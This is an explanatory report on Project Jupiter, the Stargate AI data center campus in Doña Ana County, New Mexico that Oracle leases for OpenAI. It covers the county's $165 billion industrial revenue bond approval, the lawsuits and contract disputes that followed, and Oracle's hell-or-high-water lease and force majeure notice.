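# Project Jupiter: the New Mexico data center campus that Oracle is leasing for OpenAI's Stargate

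## What is Project Jupiter, and what did Oracle confirm in January 2026?

Project Jupiter is a campus of four AI data centers, with its own gas-fueled power plant, under construction at Santa Teresa in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. Oracle, the software and cloud computing company, will rent the buildings and fill them with computers for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to use. The campus is part of Stargate, the program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to build AI data centers across the United States.

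On January 23, 2026, Oracle senior vice president Josh Pitcock published *Oracle Advances American AI Innovation and Local Economic Prosperity in New Mexico* on the company's website. He wrote that Oracle was the tenant of Project Jupiter and would occupy its four data center buildings once construction was complete, installing AI equipment there for "our customer, OpenAI". He did not give the rent, an opening date or the computing capacity.

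Most of this was already public. *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate*, the companies' announcement of September 23, 2025, named Doña Ana County as one of five new Stargate sites. Axios listed the county the same day in *OpenAI announces five new sites for Stargate data center project* (2025). County commissioners had approved bonds for the project four days earlier by a vote of four to one, as KRWG reported in *Doña Ana County commissioners vote to move forward on IRB* (2025).

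The joint announcement did not name Project Jupiter, but a fact sheet from Oracle (2025) with the same date makes clear that the project was included. The fact sheet is marked "Confidential – Oracle Internal" and is posted on the website of Jodey Arrington, a Texas congressman who attended the announcement. Its entry for Doña Ana County lists four buildings on 1,400 acres, STACK Infrastructure as the developer, and the bond vote. The same week, Deceleration's *Open AI, Oracle to Power Massive $165B 'Project Jupiter' Data Center Campus* reported that Oracle would lease the data centers and OpenAI would be the final customer. Neither company had answered the reporter's questions.

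Oracle's connection then appeared in legal papers. Green Chile Ventures, an Oracle subsidiary, asked to join a lawsuit against the county that autumn. Its filing, quoted by the journalist Heath Haussamen in *Lawsuits may be slowing Project Jupiter's progress* (2025), described "a Gigawatt-scale datacenter campus" that would serve an unnamed but prominent AI company. On November 12, Oracle America, Inc. agreed to buy up to about $125 billion of the project's bonds from the county, according to Doña Ana County's *Bond Purchase Agreement* (2025). Anyone who read that agreement could have learned of Oracle's stake ten weeks before Pitcock wrote.

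Oracle's January confirmation therefore came publicly from a named executive, after the company had earlier left reporters' questions unanswered. Pitcock also promised that Oracle would pay the campus's energy costs, and estimated construction jobs at about 4,000, up from 2,500 in earlier forecasts. The permanent jobs got more attention, with the Albuquerque Journal reporting a rise from 750 to as many as 1,500 in *Oracle doubles Project Jupiter job projections*. But Oracle's September fact sheet had already made a stronger claim of more than 1,500 jobs onsite, compared with January's "up to 1,500 jobs onsite or in the county".

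### Stargate, and what a gigawatt means

OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025, committing $500 billion to build 10 gigawatts of data center capacity. In July, OpenAI and Oracle agreed on up to 4.5 gigawatts of that capacity, in a deal the three companies valued at more than $300 billion over five years. Five more sites followed in September. Oracle took Doña Ana County, New Mexico; Shackelford County, Texas; and a Midwest site that had not yet been named. SoftBank took Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas. The partners said these sites, the first campus in Abilene, Texas, and projects with the cloud company CoreWeave brought planned capacity to nearly 7 gigawatts and investment to more than $400 billion over three years. They said they had chosen the five sites from over 300 proposals in more than 30 states.

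A gigawatt is one billion watts. A data center's capacity in gigawatts is the electrical power it can draw at any one moment. Fortune, in *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025), equated 600 megawatts with the demand of roughly 450,000 to 600,000 homes. At that rate, one gigawatt would supply 750,000 to one million homes, far more than there are in Doña Ana County, which has about 229,000 people.

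Developers measure a campus by its power because every chip and cooling pump draws on the same supply. Power is an indirect measure of computing, since newer chips do more work per watt and the same building can hold several generations of them over its life. A power plant's rating is the most its generators can produce, and a plant with no public grid behind it needs spare machines, so the rating may well exceed what the computers draw. In September 2025, Project Jupiter's developers spoke of turbines with a capacity of 700 to 900 megawatts. The permit applications that followed projected 2.8 gigawatts, according to the Albuquerque Journal.

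The September announcement gave no separate capacity figure for New Mexico, and one can't be calculated from the totals. The joint statement gives a total of more than 5.5 gigawatts for Oracle's three new sites and a possible 600-megawatt expansion near Abilene, which would leave about 4.9 gigawatts for the three sites. Oracle's fact sheet includes the existing Abilene campus in the same 5.5 gigawatts, which would leave a good deal less for them.

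### The site

The campus is southeast of the junction of state highways 136 and 9, north of the Santa Teresa Industrial Park and the port of entry to Mexico. It is a short drive from the west side of El Paso, Texas. The land is outside any town, so the county commission made the local decision on the bonds.

Most accounts, including *Rep. Stansbury Demands Answers on Project Jupiter's Water Use* (2026), from Rep. Melanie Stansbury's office, put the campus at about 1,400 acres. An unsigned October 2025 draft of Doña Ana County's *Project Jupiter Community Benefits Agreement* (2025) lists about 819 acres of private land, with a first phase of 400 acres that includes the power plant. The developers' bond application mentions land for construction logistics and possible expansion, which may explain the gap, but the documents do not reconcile the two figures.

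The Albuquerque Journal reports that construction began in September 2025, after the bond vote. In early November, when Haussamen checked with the county, the developers had a grading permit and crews were preparing the ground. The county had issued no building permits because it had received only preliminary plans.

### Who builds, who rents and who buys the computing

BorderPlex Digital Assets brought the project to New Mexico. STACK Infrastructure builds the data centers, Oracle rents them and equips them with servers, and OpenAI buys the computing capacity from Oracle. A separate set of companies handles the power supply.

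BorderPlex is an Austin firm whose chairman, Lanham Napier, used to run Rackspace, a San Antonio technology company. Napier told commissioners that BorderPlex invests in power and water to attract tenants, chiefly data centers and manufacturers, according to *Austin-based company says it plans to spend $165 billion* (Mendoza-Moyers, 2025). *Developer must guarantee Project Jupiter's rosy promises* (Haussamen, 2025) lists Alicia Keyes, a former economic development secretary of New Mexico, and George P. Bush, a former Texas land commissioner, as members of the leadership team.

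STACK, based in Denver and owned by the asset manager Blue Owl Capital, is a much larger builder and operator of data centers. Accounting Today's *AI data centers near tax break with $165B of phantom debt* reported that BorderPlex is facilitating the development and STACK is building it, and that STACK typically leases its finished capacity to technology companies. Oracle's September fact sheet also lists Orion Digital Infrastructure as a development partner. Orion agreed in February 2025 to provide power and cooling equipment for BorderPlex's campus.

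Neither BorderPlex nor STACK appears under its own name among the companies in the bond resolution of August 26, 2025. There Doña Ana County (2025) dealt with six Delaware companies, each with a defined job:

- Yucca Growth Infrastructure develops the power plant, the batteries and the microgrid, a private power system that serves one site.
- Red Chiles A, B, C and D develop the four data center buildings. Their purchasing agent is SAC III Acquisition Co., which is an affiliate of STACK.
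- Green Chile Ventures, the Oracle subsidiary, equips the buildings with servers and later replaces them.

These names appear in the permits, leases and court papers. The county's papers assign the data center buildings to the Red Chiles companies, which are on STACK's side of the partnership, so early coverage was imprecise in saying that Oracle was leasing them from BorderPlex.

The power project has changed hands, at least on paper. Acoma LLC, another Austin company, applied in late 2025 for the gas turbines' air permits. El Chuqueño, in *The Santa Teresa Data Center*, found that Acoma lists the same street address as BorderPlex, and that its applications list Acoma as operator of the microgrids and Doña Ana County as their owner. The county is the owner because, under the bond arrangement, it holds title and leases the property back. One application from the turbine plan, apparently Acoma's,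 lists Yucca Growth Infrastructure as the applicant's parent company. The shared address is weak evidence that one company owns the other, but the two plainly worked together.

Pitcock's statement in January still described gas turbines, and Oracle wrote to state regulators in March 2026 to support the permits. On April 27, Oracle announced that the campus would instead be powered by Bloom Energy's fuel cells, which turn natural gas into electricity by a chemical reaction without burning it. The New Mexico Air Quality Bureau's *Yucca Growth Infrastructure-YGI Microgrid Modeling Review Report* lists Yucca itself as the applicant for the newer permit and Bloom as the operator. BorderPlex still has a role, but a vaguer one, which Oracle's announcement describes as supporting the project's success in the state.

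### Where the $165 billion came from

The campus was first announced as a much smaller project. On February 25, 2025, the New Mexico Governor's Office reported in *Governor announces partnership with BorderPlex Digital* that BorderPlex projected $5 billion in construction spending over a decade. The release included $1.5 billion a year of computer equipment in that sum, which cannot be right, since ten years of such purchases would cost $15 billion. At the time, BorderPlex wanted a mixed campus of factories, logistics and data centers, and had agreements with the local utility, El Paso Electric, to power it.

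The earliest document with the larger number appears to be Doña Ana County's *Application for Industrial Revenue Bond Financing* (2025). Peter Kelton, a lawyer at an Albuquerque firm, submitted it on August 15 as agent for three applicants identified only as Entity A, Entity B and Entity C. A local government issues an industrial revenue bond for a private project, and only the company repays it. The bond's main effect here is a property tax exemption. The applicants forecast $15 billion for the power plant and $150 billion for the buildings and their equipment. Both sums covered a thirty-year term and allowed for replacing the computers several times. When the county released the application to Haussamen later that month, the breakdown of building costs was redacted.

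So the developers produced the figure, and the county made it public in mid-August by announcing that commissioners would consider bonds of that size. In slides for the state's Legislative Finance Committee on August 19, BorderPlex Digital (2025) promised "billions of dollars of economic growth" but gave no total. Napier presented the project to the county commission on August 26. At that meeting, the county's bond lawyer, Chris Muirhead, explained that the figure was the investment the company anticipated, not a county debt.

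The developers published the figure two days later in a press release, in which STACK Infrastructure (2025) announced its part in the project and a plan to invest "up to $165 billion over its term". Oracle and OpenAI had not yet announced their involvement. Oracle repeated the figure in its September fact sheet, again as a maximum over the project's lifetime, but Pitcock did not mention it in January.

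Haussamen's *Here's a timeline of BorderPlex Digital's public activity in New Mexico* (2025) covers the first months of the chronology below. The county's opponents give the same dates for the application and the first vote in their *Motion for Stay* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | BorderPlex hires its first New Mexico lobbyist. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announce Stargate. |
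| February 25 | Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham and BorderPlex announce the Santa Teresa campus. |
| March 20 | State Senator Michael Padilla adds private microgrids to an energy bill in the last days of the legislative session. |
| July | OpenAI and Oracle agree on up to 4.5 gigawatts of Stargate capacity. |
| August 15 | The unnamed applicants ask the county for $165 billion in bonds. |
| August 26 | Commissioners vote 4–1 to take the request to a public hearing. |
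| September 19 | Commissioners approve the bonds, again 4–1. |
| September 23 | OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank name Doña Ana County as a Stargate site. |
| October 17 | Opponents file two lawsuits over the county's approval. |
| November 12 | Oracle America agrees to buy the bonds for the computer equipment. |
| January 23, 2026 | Pitcock states that Oracle is the tenant and OpenAI its customer. |

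## What did Doña Ana County approve when it approved $165 billion in bonds?

Doña Ana County commissioners approved a property tax exemption that can last 30 years, and the bonds are the legal means of granting it. The county is not lending the $165 billion and does not owe it. If the companies behind Project Jupiter stopped paying on the bonds, the bondholders would bear the loss.

The developers promised in a leaflet for residents that the county would spend no taxpayer money and that they would fund the whole project (Project Jupiter, 2025). The county's bond lawyer had told commissioners much the same in August. The cost to the public is the tax that the county, the local schools and the other bodies that share the property tax will not collect. The size of that cost depends partly on whether the companies would have built in the county without the exemption, which nobody can now test.

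### How the bond works

An industrial revenue bond moves private property into a local government's ownership, on paper, for as long as the bond lasts. In New Mexico it goes roughly like this:

1. A company applies to the county and describes what it wants to build or buy. Commissioners vote on whether to consider the request, publish a notice at least fourteen days ahead, hold a hearing and vote on an ordinance.
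2. The county issues a bond up to an agreed maximum. A buyer, who may be the company itself or an affiliate, pays for the bond, and the money goes into the buildings and equipment.
3. The county takes legal title to that property.
4. The county leases the property back to the company, which runs it much as an owner would. The company's payments under the lease repay the bond.
5. When the bond matures, the company gets the title back. Until then the property is exempt from property tax because it belongs to the county.

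Oracle is both lender and borrower for most of Project Jupiter's bonds. Oracle America buys them, and Green Chile Ventures, the Oracle subsidiary that installs the computers, repays them, while the county holds the title. The servers cost real money, but the debt is largely bookkeeping within one corporate group. Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Centers Near Tax Break With $165 Billion of Phantom Debt* (2025) fairly calls it "phantom debt." The banks' construction loan is separate, and its lenders do take a risk on the project.

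The word "taxable" in the bonds' official name refers to income tax on the interest the bondholder receives. It does not affect the exemption for the property.

The companies will pay a flat $12 million a year instead of property tax, according to KVIA's *Doña Ana County Commissioners approve Borderplex IRBs amid public outcry*. Commissioners also passed two smaller ordinances under the state's Local Economic Development Act, which lets local governments aid certain private businesses. One, passed the same day as the bonds, gives the companies a break on gross receipts tax, New Mexico's version of a sales tax. The other, passed on October 14, reduces their building permit fees. Each vote was 4–1.

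### Why $165 billion is a ceiling and not a budget

In the August resolution, Doña Ana County gave $165 billion as the maximum total for three series of bonds, and commissioners kept that maximum in the September ordinance. It doesn't oblige anyone to spend the money. Some coverage reported this maximum as a minimum. Construction Reporter's *Massive Project Jupiter in Dona Ana County Gets Commission Approval* referred to "upwards of $165 billion" in bonds, and El Chuqueño's *Taxes, Tax Breaks and a Texas Two-Step* had the developers pledging upwards of that sum over 20 years. The 20-year period also conflicts with the companies' application, which used a 30-year term.

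Most of the $165 billion is for computers and their replacements. Oracle America's equipment accounts for roughly $125 billion and the power plant for $15 billion. That leaves about $25 billion for the four buildings, if the three series of bonds add up to the $165 billion ceiling.

The New Mexico Legislature's *Data Centers* (2025), the slides for an October 2025 committee hearing, gives a slightly different split, with $21 billion for real estate and $144 billion for furniture, fixtures and equipment. The two breakdowns use different categories, and the slides may count some of the power plant's machinery as equipment. In both, at least three quarters of the money is for things that the companies will wear out and replace.

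Based on the companies' announced figures for Stargate as a whole, $165 billion would build about three gigawatts of data centers and equip them once. The program's original target works out to $50 billion per gigawatt, and the partners' September 2025 totals work out to about $57 billion. These are the companies' own headline figures, not audited costs.

Project Jupiter is probably smaller than that, although the companies have not published its computing capacity. Green Chile Ventures described the campus in court only as gigawatt-scale. If it drew one gigawatt, the first build would cost about $50 billion to $57 billion and leave more than $100 billion for later generations of computers. At two gigawatts, the first build would cost up to $114 billion and leave perhaps $50 billion to $65 billion. Particle.news' *Doña Ana County Approves $165 Billion Bond Authorization for 'Project Jupiter'*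 reports that the developers outlined an initial $50 billion within five years, which would fit a one-gigawatt campus. But Particle.news summarizes other outlets' reporting, so this is weak evidence.

A company also has reason to ask for a high ceiling because the tax exemption applies only to property that the bonds cover. A low ceiling could leave servers installed in the 2040s taxable. And since the yearly payment to the county is flat, the companies don't pay more for a higher ceiling. The ceiling is therefore better evidence of how long they wanted the exemption to last, and for how much equipment, than of what they had decided to spend.

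The request is still very large. In the same week, Albuquerque's city council approved bonds of up to $776.6 million for a fusion company's research center, according to the City of Albuquerque's *Albuquerque City Council Authorizes $776.6 Million Industrial Revenue Bonds for Fusion Center* (2025). Doña Ana County's $165 billion ceiling was more than 200 times as high.

### What commissioners knew when they voted

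The county code lets commissioners issue industrial revenue bonds only after the county has been "fully informed" about the applicant and its plans. They must weigh jobs, the effect on the tax base with and without the bonds, the county's standing as a center of commerce, and the public's health, safety and welfare. Most of the later argument, in the commission and then in court, is about whether they had enough information to weigh these factors.

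The developers had required nondisclosure agreements, and the county manager and New Mexico State University each signed one. The manager works for the county commissioners but apparently signed without their knowledge. The manager's agreement allowed county staff to negotiate with the companies in secret but kept them from telling commissioners most of what they learned.

The application left a good deal out. Lawyers at the New Mexico Environmental Law Center listed the gaps in a letter of September 8, which is attached to Empowerment Congress of Doña Ana County's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025). Empowerment Congress is a nonprofit that works in Sunland Park and Santa Teresa, the communities nearest the site. It opposes the project, but most of the gaps its lawyers listed are in the applicants' own words. The three applicants gave their names as "TBD". They forecast 750 permanent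 jobs but marked the appendix on job types, salaries and education requirements as confidential business information. An economic impact study was still in preparation. Environmental assessments were pending, and the applicants expected to finish any required ones within six months, well after the vote. The county later released a less redacted version with more of the job and economic figures.

The companies publicly identified themselves before the hearing, but the draft agreements reached the public late. KRWG reported that the county released the bond agreement on the Monday before Friday's vote, and that many people, including City of Sunland Park officials, asked for a delay. Public comment on September 19 began at 11 a.m. and lasted more than four hours, with speakers discussing water, energy, air quality and jobs. The commissioners then approved the bonds, with Vice Chair Susana Chaparro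 the only vote against.

Chaparro objected mainly to the state of the paperwork. The commissioners had received hundreds of pages only days before the hearing, some of them blank or missing, and many of the documents were labeled "draft". Chaparro told colleagues, "I don't have a complete picture on which to ask further questions." This complaint was narrower than many residents', since a commissioner could favor the project and still want finished contracts.

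Christopher Schaljo-Hernandez, then the chair, and commissioners Manuel Sanchez, Gloria Gameros and Shannon Reynolds voted yes. Sanchez shared part of Chaparro's concern but responded by pressing for changes that would make the developers' promises legally binding. Those talks were still going on as the meeting approached. The commission explained its reasons collectively seven months later, in Doña Ana County's *A Resolution Regarding Communication on Project Jupiter* (2026). The commissioners stated that they had approved the bonds based on information from the developers, including that closed-loop cooling would limit the effect on local water. By then they had reason to doubt that the contracts protected water as they had intended, so their account is partly a criticism of the companies.

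Commissioners were also under time pressure. The applicants had written that their choice of location was still competitive and depended on the bonds, and just before the vote the developers presented approval as essential to the project. Commissioners could not easily tell whether the developers would really go elsewhere. Stargate's partners said they had looked at more than 300 proposals, so other sites existed. But OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Doña Ana County as a Stargate site four days after the vote, which suggests that the choice was nearly settled and that a short delay might not have lost the project.

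### The contracts changed after the vote

Approving the ordinance did not finish the contracts. Commissioners also gave Schaljo-Hernandez authority to approve the final form of about a dozen documents, so long as any changes were consistent with what they had passed. A conflicting change would need another vote. County rules let the board authorize its chair to sign documents on its behalf, though Heath Haussamen wrote in *Project Jupiter bond agreements are still changing* (2025) that the rule was probably meant for routine transactions. (Haussamen, whose reporting supplies much of the public record on the bonds, discloses that his spouse, state Rep. Sarah Silva, supports the project.)

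The draft leases that commissioners voted on contained the developers' promises of a water cap, the closed-loop cooling system and several million dollars in donations. By mid-October those promises were gone from the leases and appeared in a memorandum of understanding that did not look legally binding. Days later Schaljo-Hernandez produced a new community benefits agreement, which was binding by its own terms, and a lease that required Yucca Growth Infrastructure, the power plant company, to comply with it.

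Schaljo-Hernandez told Haussamen that "nothing has changed" in substance and that the work was to make sure the county got what commissioners had approved. Christine Barber, director of the New Mexico Foundation for Open Government, called it policymaking behind closed doors. She also warned the other commissioners against trying to rejoin the negotiations informally, because three of them discussing the agreements outside a public meeting could break the state's Open Meetings Act.

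Schaljo-Hernandez was right that the new agreement was firmer than the memorandum it replaced, but the claim that nothing changed is harder to accept. In eleven weeks the agreements grew from 359 pages to 1,583, and someone added the word "potable" to the water limit, so it no longer covered non-potable water. The public didn't see the signed contracts until nearly three months after the vote.

### The lawsuits over the bonds

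Two sets of opponents sued in October 2025, and one of them filed a second suit in February 2026. The suits challenge the bonds on different grounds. As of early December 2026, there were no news reports of a court ruling on whether the ordinances are valid.

The Environmental Law Center filed the broadest case on October 17 for Empowerment Congress and two residents, José Saldaña Jr. of Sunland Park and Vivian Fuller of Santa Teresa. The plaintiffs want a judge to void all three ordinances. They challenge the bonds under the county's own code, arguing that commissioners could not have been fully informed because the application lacked the information they needed to apply the four tests. But the code also directs the county to judge a project from the information in the applicant's form, so relying on the developers was not in itself improper. The plaintiffs have to show that the form was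 too incomplete to support a decision.

They also challenge the two smaller ordinances by arguing that a data center is not eligible for aid under the Local Economic Development Act, and that the companies never filed a separate application for that aid. The eligibility argument looks weaker than the claim about the bonds, because the same lawyers acknowledged in their September letter that a data center might count as a business supplying services to the public. They relied there on the state economic development department's narrower account of who qualifies.

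The county had planned to close the bond deal on October 23. To stop it, the plaintiffs asked for an emergency restraining order and, in their *Motion for Stay* of October 21, for a pause on the ordinances during the case. The closing date passed, and Haussamen suggested in *Lawsuits may be slowing Project Jupiter's progress* that the lawsuits may have caused the delay. Oracle America signed its purchase agreement on November 12, less than three weeks after the planned closing.

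The county's lawyers called the lawsuit "an improper attempt to use the courts to halt legislation they dislike", according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Judge: Project Jupiter lawsuit to proceed*, and said that the plaintiffs had shown no actual injury. One of them told the court that voters could correct a bad decision at the ballot box. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Kacey Hovden, replied that they were asking a judge to decide only whether the agreements were valid, not whether Project Jupiter was good for the county.

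In spring 2026, Judge Jennifer DeLaney refused to dismiss the case, found that the plaintiffs might be entitled to relief, and ordered the county to hand over the full record of its decision. But she also refused to suspend the ordinances while the case proceeds, and she let Yucca and Green Chile Ventures join the case to defend them. The order for the record may matter most, because the central question is what information commissioners had when they made their decision.

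The Environmental Law Center's second suit, filed on February 6, 2026, concerns a closed session in the middle of the September 19 hearing. State law lets a public body meet privately for certain purposes, but the motion to do so must name the subject with reasonable specificity. Schaljo-Hernandez read a general list that included personnel, real estate, water rights and litigation. When audience members asked for more detail, the county's interim attorney said only that the discussion was privileged.

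In October, after the center complained, commissioners retroactively approved a new motion that gave the subject as threatened litigation over Project Jupiter. The Albuquerque Journal's *Environmental group sues county over Project Jupiter financing* reports that the center considers this fix inadequate. It also reports that, according to the center, the county argues the public would have understood the subject because commissioners were debating Project Jupiter when they left the room. The new wording suggests that the first motion was too vague. It is up to the court to decide whether the October vote fixed the problem.

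Derrick Pacheco, a Las Cruces resident, brought the other October suit without a lawyer, using OpenAI's ChatGPT for guidance. He argues that commissioners issued the bonds before the county's planning and zoning commission could vote on the site's zoning. The county replied that the procedure he used does not apply to industrial revenue bonds. Judge James Foy dismissed the complaint for a second time on June 23, 2026, but again allowed him to file an amended version, according to Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico judge dismisses Project Jupiter data center lawsuit*. Foy told Pacheco to get a lawyer. Pacheco planned to refile and was considering hiring one.

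That same week, the Foundation for Open Government sued the county over withheld emails about the data center. County officials had withheld them under an exemption for plans that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack. The suit would not void the bonds, but the emails could show more about how the county came to approve them. The New Mexico Supreme Court's September 2026 rulings, covered in KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026), concerned the permitting process and did not change the status of the bond cases.

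If a court voided the bond ordinance, the project could lose its tax exemption. The county holds title to the property under agreements that depend on the ordinance, and without valid title the buildings and servers would presumably become taxable. The yearly payments to the county come from the same agreements, so they would also be in doubt. The plaintiffs in the Open Meetings Act case also want the court to order the return of any money already distributed.

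Construction would not necessarily stop. The October suit does not directly challenge the building work. In arguing that the two companies should be allowed into the case, their lawyers told DeLaney that the companies had already invested hundreds of millions of dollars, which also makes them less likely to abandon the project. Commissioners could hold a new hearing, with a fuller record, and pass the ordinance again. They would have more bargaining power than in September 2025, because a half-built campus is hard to move to another state.

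### Campaigns for and against the project

The companies and their opponents kept campaigning after the vote. Daisy Maldonado, who directs Empowerment Congress, presented state legislators with slides titled *Project Jupiter*. Maldonado argued that similar promises of jobs in other states had brought limited long-term benefits, and that the roughly 21,000 people living nearest the site, most of them Latino and working-class, already had trouble with their water. Pacheco, who had been banned from the county government center, went to a commission meeting in disguise, tried to speak and was arrested. A magistrate court dismissed the charges in March 2026 after the arresting deputy failed to appear.

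Oracle, OpenAI, BorderPlex and STACK responded with a full-page advertisement in the Albuquerque Journal in the spring of 2026, promising to be "good neighbors". A group called Elevate New Mexico was also promoting the project, and in April the State Ethics Commission sued it to force disclosure of its funding and spending. Until the group discloses its donors, the public cannot tell how much of its funding comes from companies with a financial stake in the project.

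Commissioners became more critical once the contracts were public. In April they voted to investigate the companies' water plans and negotiate with them. They also complained that the companies had not submitted environmental agreements that county staff had requested before July 6, according to New Mexico News Port's *Project Jupiter ‘out of compliance’, say Doña Ana County Commissioners and staff*. Sanchez, who had become chair, raised the possibility of asking the bond lawyers what to do if the agreements did not arrive. In September commissioners appointed 11 residents to a monitoring committee that will bring in experts on air, water and energy, according to Salas (2026), *Doña Ana County Commissioners appoint members for Project Jupiter monitoring committee*.

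The sharpest dispute over the bond agreements came in October 2026, when Oracle proposed connecting the campus to El Paso Electric, the local utility. Sanchez said the agreements prohibited such a connection and the company could be in breach if it went ahead. On October 27 commissioners, who had approved the bonds 4–1 the year before, voted 5–0 to authorize a formal notice of potential breach. *Doña Ana County commissioners authorize potential Project Jupiter breach notice* (Willis, 2026) treated the vote as an escalation. But the motion also directed county staff to talk with the companies and find "a path forward", according to *Doña Ana commissioners discuss potential breach in agreement with Project Jupiter* (Bly, 2026). Oracle's representatives had already said they would not pursue the connection without further discussion with the county.

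## What does the lease oblige Oracle to pay?

Oracle must pay rent on Project Jupiter for a reported 18 years and cannot end the lease, even if the campus has no power. The companies have not published the contract, and most of what is known about it comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters in September 2026, after Oracle warned its landlord that power might arrive late. Their accounts agree that Oracle would bear most of the cost of a delay, but don't include the rent amount.

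### The term and the rent

Cleanview's *Stargate Project Jupiter*, a profile of the campus, gives the lease term as 18 years but cites no source. The figure is plausible, since Oracle's lease at the first Stargate campus in Abilene runs for 15 years, according to Construction Owners' *Oracle's $10B Michigan Data Center Faces Funding Uncertainty*.

The rent has two stages, according to a person familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters, whose story BNN Bloomberg ran as *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026). Blue Owl Capital, STACK's owner, has put about $3 billion of its own money into the project. During construction, Oracle pays a lower rent that gives Blue Owl a return of 9 percent a year on that money. Once the campus is complete, the rent rises to give a return of about 11 percent. Oracle also pays the costs of the project's debt. It therefore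 appears to be paying already, before any servers are running.

The higher rent should start when the campus opens, which the companies plan for 2028. The Financial Times reported a more detailed schedule, with the first phase due in the first half of 2027 and the whole campus by the end of 2028. The Russian trade site ServerNews summarized that report in *Oracle может начать платить за ЦОД, которого ещё нет* (2026). Neither account makes clear whether the higher rent starts building by building or all at once.

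The project's financing allows a rough estimate of the full rent. Blue Owl's $3 billion and the banks' $18 billion construction loan total $21 billion, which is also the figure for the project's real estate in the state legislature's slides. If Oracle repaid that sum in equal payments over 18 years, at an assumed 7 percent interest, it would pay about $2.1 billion a year and $38 billion in all. The true rent would be lower if Blue Owl expects to sell or re-let the buildings afterward, and higher if construction runs over budget. The estimate excludes electricity and the computers, which Oracle buys separately.

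### Who the landlord is

Cleanview names BorderPlex as the company that leases the campus to Oracle. Reuters' source placed the landlord on Blue Owl's side, saying that Oracle sent its September notice to a Blue Owl unit and pays rent to Blue Owl. The county's bond papers support that account, since they assign the buildings to the Red Chiles companies, which are on STACK's side of the partnership. The landlord is therefore most likely one or more of those companies, but only the lease would show which of them signed it.

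The county's leases to the developers, which are part of the bond arrangement, are separate from Oracle's lease and carry duties to the public. *Project Jupiter is not a data center done right* (2026) quotes one such duty, to create at least 750 full-time jobs. Oracle's lease of the buildings falls under the county's leases, but it is a private contract between companies. The county is not Oracle's landlord and does not collect its rent.

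It is also unclear which Oracle company is the tenant. A large group often signs a lease through a subsidiary, and the landlord then asks the parent to guarantee the rent. Without such a guarantee, Green Chile Ventures, the subsidiary that equips the buildings, would be worth little to a lender as a tenant. Reporters have named only "Oracle", which suggests but doesn't prove that the parent is responsible for the rent.

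### Hell-or-high-water terms

The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that the lease has "hell-or-high-water" terms, which require a tenant to pay rent whatever happens to the property. According to *$ORCL’s New Mexico Data Center Lease has “Hell-or-High-Water” Terms* (Mark, 2026), a short blog summary of the Journal's report, Oracle cannot terminate the lease, owes rent whether or not the site has power, and is responsible for getting the power.

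Reuters' source independently gave two of these terms, that Oracle cannot terminate the lease "under any circumstances" and that Oracle is responsible for power. ServerNews, following the Financial Times, adds that Oracle must cover the loan's repayment and interest even if the campus is late. The agreement among these accounts is fairly good evidence that the terms are real, though the newspapers may have spoken to some of the same people. Someone close to Blue Owl would also have had a reason to stress how well the contract protects the company.

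Mark's summary confuses Blue Owl's equity with the project's debt, which affects the sums. It describes Oracle as liable for the debt costs "underlying Blue Owl's $3 billion equity stake", but the $3 billion is Blue Owl's own investment, and the debt is the much larger bank loan.

An ordinary commercial tenant can withhold rent if the landlord breaks a promise, or claim that the building is unusable. Some leases also let it leave if a fire or a missed deadline makes the property worthless to it. Hell-or-high-water terms remove these options. They come from equipment finance, where a bank buys a machine that a customer has chosen and wants its money back even if the machine breaks. If something goes wrong, the customer has to pay the bank first and pursue the supplier afterward.

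Lenders to data centers want the same protection because the borrower is usually a company set up for a single site, and its only income will be the rent. In Blue Owl's deals with Oracle, the investment firm typically owns the site and Oracle's rent pays off the debt, according to Blockspace's *Funding stalls for Oracle’s Michigan datacenter as Blue Owl bows out*. At Abilene, Blue Owl invested about $3 billion and raised roughly $10 billion in debt secured by Oracle's lease. A bank that lends on this basis relies mostly on Oracle's ability to pay.

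The terms matter even more at Santa Teresa than at a site with a grid connection, because a bank that took over the four buildings without electricity could not easily find another tenant. If Oracle could stop paying because the power was late, the lenders would bear the risk of decisions by state officials and pipeline regulators that they cannot influence. The lease moves that risk to Oracle, which at least chooses the power plan.

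### The force majeure notice

On September 24, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had sent its landlord a notice of force majeure, citing possible delays in securing power. A force majeure clause excuses or delays a party's contractual duties when events outside its control prevent it from meeting them. The power plant still had no air permit, and the gas pipeline that would fuel it was behind schedule.

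Oracle wanted to delay payments if the campus missed its 2028 opening, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*. Oracle was not trying to leave. KSL's *Oracle cites 'force majeure' to shield itself on data center* said the company aimed to protect itself from potential cost increases.

Both companies played down the notice. "Project Jupiter remains on our planned schedule," Oracle told CNBC, adding that it was fully committed to New Mexico. Blue Owl told Bloomberg that the financial commitments behind the project were the same as before the notice. Many contracts set a deadline for claiming force majeure, counted from the event that causes the trouble, and a party that waits until it has missed its date may lose the claim. So Oracle could have sent the notice as a precaution even if it expected to open on time. But the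 notice does show that Oracle's lawyers took the chance of a delay seriously, though the company acknowledged no such risk in public.

Oracle's shares fell by between 3 and 4 percent that day. Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc, told Barron's that investors feared Oracle would have to wait longer to collect contracted revenue, which here means OpenAI's payments. He also called Oracle's cash position the "most tenuous" among the large cloud companies. Wheatley reports that Oracle spent $28.5 billion on capital projects in its latest quarter, up from $8.5 billion a year earlier, and that $5 billion more cash went out than came in.

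Hoffman (2026) warns in *AI's financial Jenga towers start to wobble* that one missed date can cause losses for several parties at once, because data center deals combine loans, insurance policies and payments due at construction milestones. The reported lease terms for Project Jupiter would put most of those losses on Oracle, as long as Oracle can pay.

### How Oracle can claim a delay under a lease that forbids nonpayment

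The notice doesn't conflict with the lease, because a contract can fix what a tenant owes and still allow the dates to change. According to Reuters' source, if the claim succeeds, Oracle will pay the lower construction-stage rent for longer. The higher rent will then start later but still run for the full period originally planned.

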